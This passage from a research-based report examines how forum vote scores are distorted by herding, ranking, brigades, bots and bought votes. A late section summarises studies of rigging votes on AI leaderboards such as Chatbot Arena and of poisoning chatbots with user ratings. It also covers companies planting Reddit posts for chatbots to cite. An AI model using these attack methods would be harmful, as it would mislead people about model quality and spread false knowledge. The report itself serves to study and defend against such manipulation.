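The odds ratio is A's odds of approval divided by B's. In the example, the true ratio is 2.33. A's a/d is 1 and B's is 5, so the observed ratio is 2.33/5, or 0.47, and B appears to be ahead. If a/d is the same for both comments, it cancels out, even if one of them attracts many more votes. Net score, however, depends on the number of votes. If 60% of 10,000 readers like a comment, and 3% of those who like it and 3% of the rest vote, its net score is 60, which is higher than A's 40.

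The same cancellation helps researchers who use logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds, to study which features of a comment win approval. A result in the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) implies that a constant a/d shifts the model's baseline by log(a/d) but leaves the estimated effect of each feature unchanged. But if the ratio is higher for jokes than for serious comments, the model will overestimate how much humour increases approval.

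The video game store Steam provides some evidence on how much rankings change when different people respond. In October 2019, it began asking players for a review after about three hours of play. *Ask More, Hear Less* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses 21.6 million reviews of 315 games to compare those written just before the three-hour point with those written just after. With the prompt, players wrote 4.25 times as many reviews just after that point as just before, and the gap between the two groups in the share of positive reviews grew by 6.6 percentage points.

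If the prompt had multiplied every game's odds of a positive review by the same factor, the games' order would not have changed. Agreement with professional critics changed little at first but was lower by 2021–22. This is mildly reassuring about rankings, though a prompt that reaches every player affects votes more uniformly than the enthusiasm of one comment's fans does.

### When skew does little harm

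Low turnout alone does not bias a score. If 1% of 10,000 readers vote, and whether they vote has nothing to do with their opinion, the 100 votes are as good as a random sample of 100 readers. They give a much better estimate of approval than the 6,400 skewed votes in the earlier example. For the same reason, people who vote hundreds of times as often as others do not bias a score unless their tastes differ from everyone else's.

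Unequal voting also distorts the result less when opinion is nearly unanimous. If 98% of readers approve and one side votes 2.5 times as often as the other, apparent approval is still between 95% and 99%. To make opinion look evenly split, the disapprovers would have to vote 49 times as often as the approvers. That is unlikely among ordinary readers but quite possible if a small group sets out to bury a comment.

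A large difference in approval can also keep unequal voting from reversing the order of two comments, especially if the developer uses upvote share. Suppose 90% of readers like one comment and 30% like another, with equal audiences. If everyone else votes at a rate of 1%, the less popular comment's fans would have to vote at a rate above 21% for it to win on upvote share, but only above 5% for it to win on net score.

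## How do early votes and rankings shape the final score?

On most platforms, readers can see how earlier readers voted, and the platform uses those votes to decide who sees the item next. The calculations so far left out both effects. They were based on the assumptions that people voted independently and that competing comments had equal audiences.

An early vote can change the final score in two ways. One is *herding*, in which later viewers see the score and judge the comment more kindly because it already has upvotes, or become more inclined to vote at all. The other is exposure, in which an upvote moves the comment up the page and more people see it, even if the score doesn't influence how they vote.

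Extra exposure inflates the net score but leaves the share of upvotes roughly unchanged. Herding that changes people's judgment also shifts that share, so correcting for audience size won't remove the distortion from the inferred norm.

Ordinary voting records can't easily show either effect, because a good comment attracts upvotes both early and late. Researchers need early votes that are unrelated to a comment's quality, and the simplest way to get them is to cast them at random.

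### One planted vote

*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports an experiment on an unnamed social news site similar to Reddit. Over five months from December 2010, the researchers randomly assigned 101,281 new comments to three groups. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, 4,049 comments got an immediate upvote, 1,942 got a downvote and 95,290 got neither. The site's users, who did not know about the experiment, then cast 308,515 votes on these comments.

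The next person to view a comment was 32% more likely to upvote it if it had a planted upvote. These comments ended up with scores 25% higher on average than untouched ones, and according to MIT News they were 30% more likely to reach a very high score. Users did not downvote them more often to compensate. *Meta*, a LessWrong post about the experiment, quotes the researchers' explanation that "in the absence of a correction, positive herding accumulated over time".

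The average effect was less than one vote. Comments got about three votes each, so their average score can't have been much above three, and the effect was 25% of that. A gain of that size could reverse the order of two comments with scores of 3 and 4, but would rarely do so for scores of 5 and 500.

The experiment isolates herding because the site did not sort comments by popularity. A planted vote changed the number beside a comment but not its place on the page, so it should have had little effect on how many people saw the comment. The additional upvotes must have come from a change in how viewers judged the comment or in how many of them voted.

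The planted votes probably affected scores both by drawing in more voters and by changing some people's opinions. The site's users tended to upvote, so higher turnout alone would have raised scores. Taylor explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* how the researchers tried to separate the two effects. They followed the same users over time and recorded whether each one upvoted, downvoted or abstained. The planted votes brought in more voters, but not noticeably different kinds of people. The proportion of upvotes also changed within subgroups of users, which suggests that some people's opinions had changed.

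A planted downvote had no lasting effect on the average score. Some viewers also downvoted the comment, but others upvoted it, apparently to correct an unfair judgment, and the two responses cancelled out. The sociologist Duncan Watts, who was not involved in the research, suggested to MIT News that this asymmetry would be easier to explain if the site's users were generally positive. On a more hostile site, people might leave an unfair downvote uncorrected.

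The researchers found herding in comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but could not detect it in comments on economics, IT, general news or "fun". They had only about 4,000 upvoted comments across the seven topics, so they could have missed a modest effect. If the difference is real, though, someone comparing a politics forum with an IT forum could mistake stronger herding for stronger approval.

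### When a vote also moves the post

On Reddit, a vote changes an item's rank as well as its score. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment there from September 2013 to January 2014. Every two minutes, a program picked the newest post on the site and, at random, upvoted it, downvoted it or left it alone. The vote came after a random delay of up to an hour. Four days later, the program recorded the post's score, and the researchers subtracted their own vote. The final sample was 93,019 posts, about 31,000 in each group.

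A planted upvote raised the average final score by 11.02%, and a planted downvote lowered it by 5.15%. Upvoted posts were 7.9% more likely than untouched ones to reach a score of 1,000, and 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000. Delaying the vote by an hour made little difference.

These averages do not describe a typical post, because one extra upvote barely changed the scores of most posts but greatly raised those of a few. At least half the posts finished with a score of 2 or less, and the planted votes had the most effect among the higher-scoring ones.

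Glenski and Weninger attribute most of the increase to visibility. This is plausible because most votes on Reddit are upvotes, so more viewers usually mean a higher score. But their experiment can't separate exposure from herding, because each planted vote changed the displayed score along with the rank. The smaller increase than in the earlier experiment (11% versus 25%) also doesn't show that ranking weakens herding, because one experiment used posts and the other used comments, on sites that may have had very different average scores.

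Glenski and Weninger also planted votes on Reddit comments and found nearly the opposite of what Muchnik and colleagues had. A downvote lowered a comment's average final score by 37.4%, while an upvote did not significantly raise it. They suggest that in busy threads a single downvote may have pushed a comment out of the 200 that Reddit displayed by default.

However, the comment groups differ in size by more than chance can explain. Each comment was equally likely to get an upvote, a downvote or no vote, yet the final sample has 35,704 upvoted comments and 28,952 untouched ones. If comments dropped out of the sample for reasons connected with the planted votes, the groups may not be comparable. The post groups are almost equal in size, so the results for posts are more reliable.

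Early votes can also influence what people write next. There was a hint of this in the political discussion experiment described earlier. In *Good Question!*, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) tested it on Stack Overflow in 2022 by giving upvotes to a random subset of 22,856 new questions. Within four weeks, 28.8% of the users who received a planted upvote asked another question, compared with 27.1% of the others, and 18.4% answered somebody else's question, compared with 16.3%. A second upvote had no additional effect.

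An upvote on Stack Overflow raises a question's rank, which makes it more likely to get an answer. Wachs and colleagues attribute most of the increase in asking to the upvote itself, but a substantial part of the increase in answering to the added visibility. Questions in the comparison group were more likely to drop out of the sample, mainly because users deleted them, but the results held under worst-case assumptions about the missing questions.

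The experiment measured how much people contributed but not what they wrote. Wachs and colleagues cite an earlier study of Reddit's Gold awards, which users bought for one another. Recipients posted more, and their new posts resembled the ones that had won the award. If upvotes work the same way, early voters will gradually change the descriptive norm as well as the scores.

### How ranking multiplies an early lead

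Reddit used to publish the formula for its default "hot" ranking. For posts with more upvotes than downvotes, it was:

hot = log₁₀(upvotes − downvotes) + t/45,000

Here t is the posting time in seconds since a fixed date, so newer posts start with a higher value. Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, gives an equivalent version that subtracts a post's age instead, and notes that the site's front page used a more complicated method.

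Going from one net vote to ten adds 1 to the logarithm, and arriving 45,000 seconds (12.5 hours) later adds 1 to the time term. A post with ten net votes therefore ranks level with a post that has one net vote and arrived 12.5 hours later. Matching a one-vote post that arrived 25 hours later takes 90 more votes, and matching one that arrived 37.5 hours later takes another 900. The second net vote raises a post's score as much as arriving 3 hours and 46 minutes later would, and the 101st raises it as much as arriving about 3 minutes later.

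Suppose two people post the same link with the same title to a subreddit at the same moment. Each post starts with its author's automatic upvote, and 5% of the people who see either post will upvote it. One early reader happens to upvote post A, and nobody else votes on post B. If ten new posts arrive every hour and get no further votes, three hours later B is below 30 newer posts, while A is still above all of them.

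Suppose 300 people see A during those three hours, and only ten see B as it slides down the page. A gains about 15 upvotes, and B probably gains none. A now has 17 net votes to B's one, and its lead, which was worth less than 4 hours of freshness, is now worth more than 15. Nobody judged A more favourably because of its score. If readers also herded, and were 32% more likely to upvote A than B, A would gain about 20 upvotes instead of 15.

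A eventually loses its lead in the ranking as it ages. Even a post with 10,000 net votes stays ahead of brand-new posts for only 50 hours, and later votes do little for its exposure. But by then the scores are far apart, and someone who reads them as approval will conclude that the subreddit loved one post and ignored its twin. Because a head start matters so much, some builders of preference datasets treat the higher-scoring of two comments as preferred only if it was posted after the other.

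Hacker News doesn't allow downvotes on stories. In 2014, it ranked them by (upvotes − 1)^0.8 / (age in hours + 2)^1.8, multiplied by penalties for certain kinds of story. Without penalties, a half-hour-old story with 3 upvotes ranked level with a ten-hour-old story with about 69.

Stoddard measured the effect of exposure by comparing articles that entered the main ranking within 30 minutes of submission and with exactly three upvotes. The competition at that moment determined whether such an article started on the first page, which held 30 articles, or on a later one. Those that started on the first page finished with a median of 35 upvotes, compared with 5 for the second page and 4 for the third. After allowing for the time and day of submission, Stoddard estimates that starting on the first page added an average of 57 upvotes. The average is higher than the median because a few articles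 did extremely well.

Reddit's current ranking formula is unpublished, so nobody outside the company can say exactly how much an early vote is worth. Researchers can still test the effect of a higher rank. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of r/popular, a feed of trending posts. Each screenshot had ten posts, and participants picked one to three they would like to read more about. The researchers rotated the posts so that different people saw the same post at different ranks, and hid the upvote and comment counts from some participants.

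Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut a participant's odds of picking it by about 40%. For example, if 25% would have picked it at the top, about 17% would pick it lower down. Participants rarely named rank as a reason for their choices. The browsing logs described earlier showed a steeper decline, but the top posts in those logs may also have been better.

Showing or hiding the numbers did not detectably change which posts participants picked, or how relevant, trustworthy or well made they thought a post was. This is evidence that rank matters more than visible scores for attracting attention. But every post in the feed was already popular, so participants may have learned little from the numbers. The experiment measured interest in reading a post, not votes, so it doesn't contradict the herding that Muchnik and colleagues found among voters.

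### The same songs in eight worlds

On a real platform, each post has only one history, so researchers can't see what other score it might have received. Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), solved this by running several histories side by side. They built a website where 14,341 participants, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked.

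Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. A song's popularity in this independent group served as the measure of its quality. The researchers randomly divided the others among eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song in every world started with no downloads.

The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid, in a new random order for each participant. The second time, participants who could see download counts saw the songs in a single column, with the most downloaded song at the top.

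To measure how much luck mattered, the researchers compared each song's share of downloads between every pair of worlds and averaged the differences. A song with 2% of downloads in one world, 6% in another and 10% in a third would have differences of 4, 4 and 8 points, which average about 5.3. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song has the same share and approaches 1 if one song gets every download.

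In both experiments, all eight worlds had more inequality than the independent group, and songs' shares differed more between worlds than between random halves of that group. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Songs of average quality varied most in rank.

In the first experiment, the songs were in random order, so the download counts alone caused the increase in inequality. Inequality increased further in the second experiment, probably because the songs were ranked by popularity, although the layout had also changed from a grid to a column.

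Participants had to choose which songs to play before they could judge them. A later analysis of the data, which Stoddard summarises, found that download counts influenced which songs people played, but not how likely they were to download a song once they had heard it. A visible number can therefore work much like a high rank, by directing attention. It may influence judgment more when people vote on short comments, which they can read without first choosing and opening them.

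Salganik and Watts later tested whether false popularity could become real. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), they inverted the songs' true popularity and showed the false figures to some of their 12,207 participants. Most songs then moved towards their false popularity, but the overall ranking did not stay inverted.

*Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026) reports an experiment that applied the idea of parallel histories to AI agents choosing scientific papers. When agents could see one another's choices, a paper that was 10 percentage points more popular than expected in a community's first 10 visits was 3.09 points more popular in the next 90. When they could not, it was 0.19 points more popular. Visible choices also concentrated attention on papers that the agents already favoured, without much changing the order of popularity. The result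 shows that early differences can persist without any human desire to fit in, though AI agents may not herd as people do.

### Separating the effects in ordinary data

Few researchers can plant votes on a live site or build their own market. Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019) tried to estimate the same effects in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, using the public records of three Stack Exchange sites that cover English, mathematics and computer use. The sites show each answer's score and list the highest-scored answer first by default.

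An ordinary regression compares answers that have many early votes with answers that have few, and treats the difference in later votes as an effect of the early ones. Much of that difference may reflect quality, since better answers do well in both periods. Dev and colleagues therefore used *instrumental variables*, a method economists developed for this kind of problem. It requires a variable that affects the early votes but is otherwise unrelated to the later ones. They used how soon after the question an answer was posted and its place in the order of answers.

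In the simplest version of the method, with one cause and one instrument, the estimate is a ratio:

effect of an early vote = difference in later votes / difference in early votes

The estimate compares answers that arrived promptly with answers that arrived late. If prompt answers have on average 4 more early votes and 2 more later votes, each early vote is estimated to produce half a later vote. The researchers' model is more complicated because it estimates the effects of score and position together. They counted a vote as early if it came before the answers to a question had received a set share of their eventual total votes, and they tried shares from 5% to 30%.

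Compared with this method, ordinary regression overstated the influence of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3 and understated the effect of position by a factor of up to 1.9. In a separate analysis of authors' reputations, regression also understated the effect of gold badges, the site's rarest award, by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2. Studies that treat the correlation between early and late votes as herding may therefore exaggerate herding and miss some of the effect of position.

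The new estimates assume that an answer's timing affects its later votes only through its early votes and position, which can't be tested with the data. Experts may answer faster, and the researchers concede that reputation, which they controlled for, is an imperfect measure of expertise. The first answer may also make the obvious points, so that later ones seem redundant. In that case, faster answers would get more votes both early and later for a reason other than herding or position.

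An experiment by Hogg and Lerman supports the same conclusion, however. They asked online workers to recommend stories and varied both the order of the stories and the visible signals. *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, 2017) reports that these signals affected popularity about half as much as position and content did.

Stoddard asked how badly all this distorts the final ranking, and found less distortion than expected. The study recorded votes on Hacker News and five large subreddits every ten minutes for about two weeks in 2014, and modelled the expected number of votes in each interval as:

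votes = exp(position + quality + a × age + b × log(score))

Each term inside the exponential multiplies the voting rate, so an article with twice the appeal of another gets twice as many votes in the same position. Quality is the score an article would have received if every article had reached the same number of people and nobody could see earlier votes. Stoddard tested the method on the eight worlds of the music experiment. It underestimated total downloads in a group that saw the songs in random order without download counts, but predicted the songs' relative popularity very well.

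The rank correlation between estimated quality and final score was 0.80 on Hacker News and between 0.54 and 0.75 in the subreddits, compared with 0.57 in the music experiment. Few mediocre articles became hits, and few very good ones ended with low scores. This is evidence against the view that scores are mostly luck. However, Stoddard had no independent judgments of the articles and estimated quality from the same votes that made up the scores, which probably raises the correlation.

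More importantly, the analysis leaves out articles that hardly anyone saw. Of about 5,000 articles submitted to Hacker News during the study, only 1,500 reached the main ranking. The others may have included many that readers would have liked. Stoddard also looked at YouTube videos submitted to r/videos in 2012. Among those that became popular there and had more than a million views on YouTube, 41% had failed the first time someone submitted them to the subreddit.

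The two sets of results are consistent if early luck largely determines which posts get an audience and approval has more influence on how well those posts do afterwards. In that case, a high score is reasonable evidence that voters liked a post, but a low score may only mean that few people saw it.

### What happens when platforms change the display

Abeliuk and colleagues compared several ways to weaken these effects. They recruited 1,621 people through Google advertisements and showed each person ten science stories. Each participant opened one story and decided whether to recommend it. The researchers tested each of four displays in four separate worlds of about 100 people. In the table, "recommendation rate" means the share of people who recommended a story after opening it.

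| Order of stories | Earlier recommendations | Top story's share of recommendations | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most recommended first | Visible | 50% | 0.57 |
| Highest recommendation rate first | Visible | 35% | 0.52 |
| Highest recommendation rate first | Hidden | 27% | 0.45 |
| Random | Hidden | 19% | 0.35 |

When stories were listed by number of recommendations, a different story won in each of the four worlds. In two of them, the winner was the first story anyone had recommended, and two of the winners had low recommendation rates. When stories were listed by recommendation rate, with earlier recommendations visible, the same two good stories led in every world.

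The evidence for hiding scores is mixed. In this experiment, hiding them reduced the top story's share from 35% to 27%, but made no statistically clear difference to how much results varied between worlds. The researchers calculate that they would have needed 50 worlds per display to detect a difference as small as the one they saw. Chan and colleagues found no effect from hiding the numbers. Glenski and Weninger describe an older study in which Wu and Huberman compared two rating platforms. Opinions followed regular patterns on the platform that hid earlier ratings, and tended to become either neutral or polarised on the one that showed them. But other differences between the platforms may explain this.

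Reddit lets a subreddit hide the scores of new comments for a set time. Muchnik and colleagues' results suggest that this should reduce herding, but none of these experiments tested it on a live forum. Hiding the score also does not change a comment's exposure, because the site can still use the score to rank it.

Random order removes the link between votes and exposure, and it produced the most equal results in the table, but readers spend as much time on poor items as on good ones. Lerman and Hogg, whose work Glenski and Weninger also summarise, found that random order gave the least biased ratings but could show people a lot of uninteresting material. A platform that wanted a fairer measure of approval could use random order for a small share of visits, or for the first hour after a comment appears.

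Another option is to sort comments by a cautious estimate of their upvote share. Codidact's weighted share, described earlier, is the midpoint of a range of plausible values. A platform can use the bottom of the range instead:

lower bound = (p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of upvotes, n is the number of votes, and setting z to 2 gives a range with roughly 95% confidence. Codidact's formula gives 0.78 both to a comment with 5 upvotes and no downvotes and to one with 40 upvotes and 10 downvotes. The lower bounds of their ranges are 0.56 and 0.67, so the comment with more votes ranks higher.

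Audience size still matters under this rule, though much less than under net score. For a comment with only upvotes, the bound simplifies to n/(n + 4). A comment with a single upvote starts at 0.20 and would need nine upvotes and no downvotes to overtake the one at 0.67. It would have to collect them further down the page, where fewer people would see it. An early downvote would cut its bound from 0.20 to 0.09.

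The closest test of such a rule is Abeliuk and colleagues' ordering by recommendation rate, which did well but had two advantages over any real forum. The researchers pooled the results from all 16 worlds to estimate each story's rate, whereas a platform has only one world. They also knew how many people had opened a story without recommending it, while an upvote share leaves out everyone who read a comment and didn't vote.

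Statistical methods can also adjust votes after they are cast. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) describes a method that gives less weight to votes that agree with the majority so far and more weight to votes that go against it. In one example, an answer gets three upvotes and then three downvotes, while another gets upvotes and downvotes in turn. Both have a net score of zero, but the method rates the first answer slightly lower, at −0.146 compared with −0.118, because its downvoters went against a clear majority. However, the order of the votes alone can't show whether a run of upvotes came from people following one another or from people who each liked the answer independently.

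## How much do brigades, bots and bought votes distort scores?

A run of upvotes can come from people who agreed in advance to cast them, or from one person with fifty accounts. These voters want to change the score, and many try to pass for ordinary readers, so their effect is hard to measure.

### Brigade or turnout?

A surge of votes on a post can have several causes. People from elsewhere may follow a link to the post and vote independently. A group may go there together to move the score, which is called *brigading*. Someone may have paid for votes or cast them from automated accounts. Or the community's own members, most of whom rarely vote, may vote in unusually large numbers because the topic matters to them.

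A large turnout of members looks much like a brigade to anyone who sees only the votes. Suppose the moderators of a gardening forum propose a ban on photographs, and 300 members who haven't voted for months downvote the proposal within an hour. If a rival forum had sent 300 people, the record would also show many votes in one direction, in a short time, from accounts that seldom vote there. The platform can search its logs for the page each voter came from and for earlier visits to the forum, but outside researchers can't. Even with the logs, the platform can't settle every case, because some people belong to both forums and members sometimes urge one another to vote.

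The members' downvotes are evidence that members dislike the proposal, although people with strong feelings are overrepresented, but those from the rival forum are evidence only about that forum. A platform or researcher who discards every surge will also lose genuine disapproval, especially on the subjects members care about most.

Odd behaviour by a single account is weak evidence of cheating. The busiest voter in Mills's records, for example, passed Reddit's anti-cheating checks and may just have been very keen.

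### How often a link brings a crowd

The best measurements of crowds from other subreddits count comments, not votes. In *Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web*, Kumar, Hamilton and colleagues (2018) examined 137,113 cases between January 2014 and April 2017 in which a post in one subreddit linked to a post in another. They paired each linked post with an unlinked post from the same subreddit and about the same time. They counted comments by members of the linking subreddit in the 12 hours before and after the link went up. On average, these comments increased 8.8-fold on the linked posts and 1.6-fold on the comparison posts.

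The researchers counted a link as sending people over if the increase was more than 1.6-fold, and 22,075 links (16%) met that threshold. The threshold is low, since going from one comment to two would meet it. The linking post was hostile to its target in only 1,809 of these cases, or 1.3% of all links. That number is rough, because the program that judged hostility agreed with human labels only 80% of the time. Fewer than 1% of the linking subreddits started 74% of the hostile surges.

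Open hostility was therefore rare, and a few communities caused most of it. But the other 20,266 crowds may have affected scores too, because visitors who aren't hostile still vote by their own standards. Many visitors probably voted without commenting, so the actual crowds may have been much larger. The researchers also left out anyone who had recently commented in both subreddits.

In the month after the hostile surges, the visitors commented more in the subreddit they had attacked, and the members who had defended it commented less. If voting changed in the same way, the subreddit's later scores reflected a different group of people, even though every vote was genuine. *Extracting Inter-community Conflicts in Reddit* (2018) found that such conflicts often run in both directions, so a researcher comparing two rival subreddits may be using distorted scores from both.

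### Why items with few votes suffer most

Suppose 20 people agree to downvote three comments, each of which has 80% upvotes.

| Votes before (up / down) | Net score before | Net score after | Upvote share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 / 2 | 6 | −14 | 27% |
| 80 / 20 | 60 | 40 | 67% |
| 800 / 200 | 600 | 580 | 78% |

The group makes the first comment look widely disliked and barely affects the third. Any group can turn a majority of upvotes into a majority of downvotes if it has more members than the comment has net upvotes. Doing this would take seven people for the first comment and 601 for the third. On the four news sites that Cheng and colleagues studied, about nine in ten comments had fewer than ten votes, so ten people could have outvoted everyone else on any of those comments.

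In a test on Reddit, fake votes worked better in a smaller community. Researchers from the consulting firm Thinkst secretly voted with fake accounts, and later apologised. According to VICE, they easily got posts onto the front page of r/netsec, a subreddit with about 130,000 subscribers. They had less success on r/worldnews, which had more than 6 million, but could still cut a post's score from 70 to 30.

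SiliconANGLE (2016) reported that two journalists used fake votes to get two invented stories onto Reddit's front page for less than $200. The report doesn't show how often such attempts worked.

People who buy upvotes usually want visibility, which is the subject of *Manipulating Visibility of Political and Apolitical Threads on Reddit via Score Boosting* (Carman, Koerber and colleagues, 2018). Deleting the fake votes later doesn't undo the attention they attracted or remove the genuine votes that came with it. For example, Glenski and Weninger found that the upvotes they planted raised the average score of posts even after they subtracted the planted votes.

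### What the removed votes reveal

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, wrote on June 16, 2026, that the company was revoking nearly 2 million inauthentic votes a day, PPC Land reported. Reddit repeated the number in a statement on July 6. According to Social Media Today, the figure refers to votes on posts over the previous three months.

The number of votes removed doesn't reveal how many fake ones remain, because that depends on the share Reddit catches. If d is that share, then:

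remaining fake votes = removed votes × (1 − d)/d

Reddit's 2 million removals a day don't show how many fake votes it misses. If it catches 99% of fake votes, about 20,000 a day get through. If it catches 90%, about 220,000 do, and if it catches 40%, 3 million do.

Calculating the detection rate, d, requires knowing how many fakes there were. In the Thinkst test, researchers ran 50 fake accounts on r/netsec, and moderators identified 20 of them, or 40%. But the moderators were volunteers without access to Reddit's logs, and the test took place years before Reddit's current detection systems existed. Reddit or an outside auditor could repeat the exercise by planting a known number of fake votes and counting how many the systems catch.

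Changes over time are just as hard to interpret, because a rise in removals can mean more cheating or better detection. When Reddit announced in July that it was catching more spam, it credited better tools and said spam had not meaningfully increased, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026). In March 2009, Reddit's software rejected almost 890,000 votes on posts, or 29,000 a day, about a fifth of all those cast. The daily number of rejected votes has since grown about 70-fold, while the daily audience has grown about 260-fold. Cheating may have become rarer relative to the audience, detection may have become worse, or a smaller share of visitors may vote. Outsiders don't have the current total number of votes, so they can't calculate what fraction Reddit removes.

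Some removed votes may also be genuine. Social Media Today reports that Reddit has reduced false positives in its detection of spam and hate speech by more than 40%, but that figure doesn't show how many remain, or how often Reddit mistakes enthusiastic members for a brigade. Reddit also has a commercial interest in these figures because, as PPC Land points out, Reddit's pitch to advertisers depends on the claim that its conversations are authentic.

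### Bots and planted posts in 2026

In March 2026, Reddit announced that accounts showing "fishy" signs of automation would have to prove that a human runs them. Huffman said that such checks would be rare and would not affect most users, as Roth reported in *Reddit accounts with 'fishy' bot-like behavior*. The rule should hinder the bots that Reddit suspects, but it does little about brigades or paid voters, who are human and can pass the check.

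Reddit's efforts to protect users can also make detection harder. In 2025, it let users hide their posting history, and PPC Land reports that moderators then saw bot farms using the feature to avoid notice. Reddit's automated systems still have access to hidden histories, but moderators rely on posting histories to spot suspicious accounts by hand. Moderators made more than 52% of all post and comment removals in the second half of 2025.

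Companies now have another reason to manipulate Reddit, because AI chatbots often repeat what they find there. In May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental treatments, told members that companies selling peptides and hormone therapy were planting posts for chatbots to pick up. The moderators banned new posts on both subjects (Koebler 2026, *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*). The ban also stops members from posting about their real experiences, so the subreddit's later posts will be a poorer guide to what members think of these treatments.

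Reddit told 404 Media that it uses human reviewers and automated systems to find manipulative content, according to Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts*. Reddit may remove such content too late to keep chatbots from citing it. The founder of one marketing agency told Bloomberg, in a story carried by The Star, that ChatGPT had cited some of the agency's posts within a day, and that Reddit had since removed some of the cited posts.

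Planted posts change the apparent descriptive norm by making it look as though more people use or recommend a product. Fake upvotes on those posts would change the apparent injunctive norm as well. These reports don't give the number of planted posts that also received fake votes.

The relaunched Digg, a news-sharing site that once competed with Reddit, said bots contributed to its closure. Its open beta began on January 14, 2026, and ended about two months later, according to TechSpot. Chief executive Justin Mezzell wrote that spammers had targeted the site within hours of its launch. Digg banned thousands of accounts but still could not trust its votes and comments, Engadget reported in *Digg shuts down for a 'hard reset'*.

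In the statement Daily Dot quotes, Mezzell also said that the company had not found "product-market fit", so a shortage of real users may have mattered as well. The two problems are related, because a given number of bots can distort scores more on a new site, which has few genuine votes, than on an established rival.

### Blurred counts

Reddit deliberately blurs some of the counts it displays so that people who cast fake votes can't easily tell whether those votes worked, which leaves researchers with inexact data too. While Glenski and Weninger were planting votes in 2013 and 2014, Reddit blurred each post's totals of upvotes and downvotes but guaranteed that the difference between them was accurate. An earlier paper on the experiment, *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015), explains that the researchers could therefore rely on net scores. In 2014, after they had collected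 their data, Reddit removed the totals and switched to a score that was only roughly accurate.

Small random changes matter most when scores are low. Suppose Reddit displayed each score one too high, one too low or exactly right, with equal probability. Two comments with true scores of 3 and 4 would appear in the wrong order one time in nine and tied two times in nine. Comments with scores of 50 and 60 would always appear in the right order. Over thousands of comments, these errors would barely affect the average score.

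Until December 2016, some of Reddit's masking rules artificially lowered scores, sometimes enough to make a post look mass-downvoted. Reddit then dropped those rules and recalculated the scores of older posts, many of which rose, according to *Reddit upvote downvote scoring system recalculation* (2016). Some apparent brigades in older data may therefore be products of Reddit's own software. Because these errors all lowered scores, averaging across posts doesn't cancel them out. Two datasets can also give different scores for the same post if researchers saved one before the recalculation and the other after it.

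Removing fake votes has a similar effect, since a score saved an hour after posting may include votes that Reddit later deletes. Even moderators don't know exactly how the system works. One who helped run a Bitcoin forum told Bitcoin Magazine that Reddit kept its methods "closely guarded", and suspected that some cheating got through.

### Votes that rank and train AI models

Some websites rank AI models by public vote. On the best known, Chatbot Arena (also called LMArena), a visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula used in the reward models described earlier. Companies have an incentive to cheat because a high rank can bring them publicity and customers.

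Researchers have used simulations based on past votes to estimate how many dishonest votes would change a model's rank on a leaderboard. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated that 696 votes would move the second-placed model to first, and 3,127 would move the fifth-placed model there. The attacker would have to submit far more prompts than votes, about 206,000 in the second case, because the site chooses which models to show. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found a more efficient strategy that could improve a model's rank with hundreds of new votes on a leaderboard with about 1.7 million genuine ones.

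In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used a smaller set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Manipulating fewer than 2% of the votes moved many models up two or three places, and manipulating up to 10% moved some up 15 to 20 places. Models near the top were harder to move, partly because they had already been in more comparisons.

Changes in rank can exaggerate the damage. If two models' scores differ by 0.02, people prefer the higher-scoring one only 50.5% of the time, so swapping their ranks barely misleads anyone about quality. A rise of 15 places is harder to dismiss. All three papers show what an attacker could do, without showing that anyone has done it. In January 2025, Chatbot Arena's operators said they knew of no attempts to manipulate the rankings.

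The site already had protection against bots, limits on how fast people could vote, and software to detect malicious users. After the first paper's team warned them in August 2024, the operators began adding logins and tests to tell humans from bots. These measures make an attack more expensive, but they can't identify a real person who votes dishonestly. Some rating systems address that problem by requiring agreement between people who usually disagree.

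Developers also train chatbots on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Most earlier research on tampering with training data assumed that the attacker could write both the prompt and the answer, or had access to some other part of the training process. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that users can influence a model trained on their feedback, and plant false knowledge that then reaches other users, just by rating its answers. A large volume of ratings offers limited protection, because very few may concern an obscure subject, and a small group could supply most of those.

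## What does a reward model learn from forum votes?

Developers have used forum votes to build datasets of preferences between two comments. But forum readers vote on each comment separately, at different times, and may never see the other one. The developers therefore have to decide which differences in score count as a preference, and a reward model learns from those decisions as well as from the votes.

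### The Stanford dataset

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset has 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits, with both comments in each pair replying to the same post. Kawin Ethayarajh and three colleagues built it for training reward models, and picked well-known subreddits where people ask questions and readers value helpful, reasonably objective answers. A quarter of the pairs come from two cooking forums, r/askculinary and r/askbaking, and less than 1% come from r/asksocialscience.

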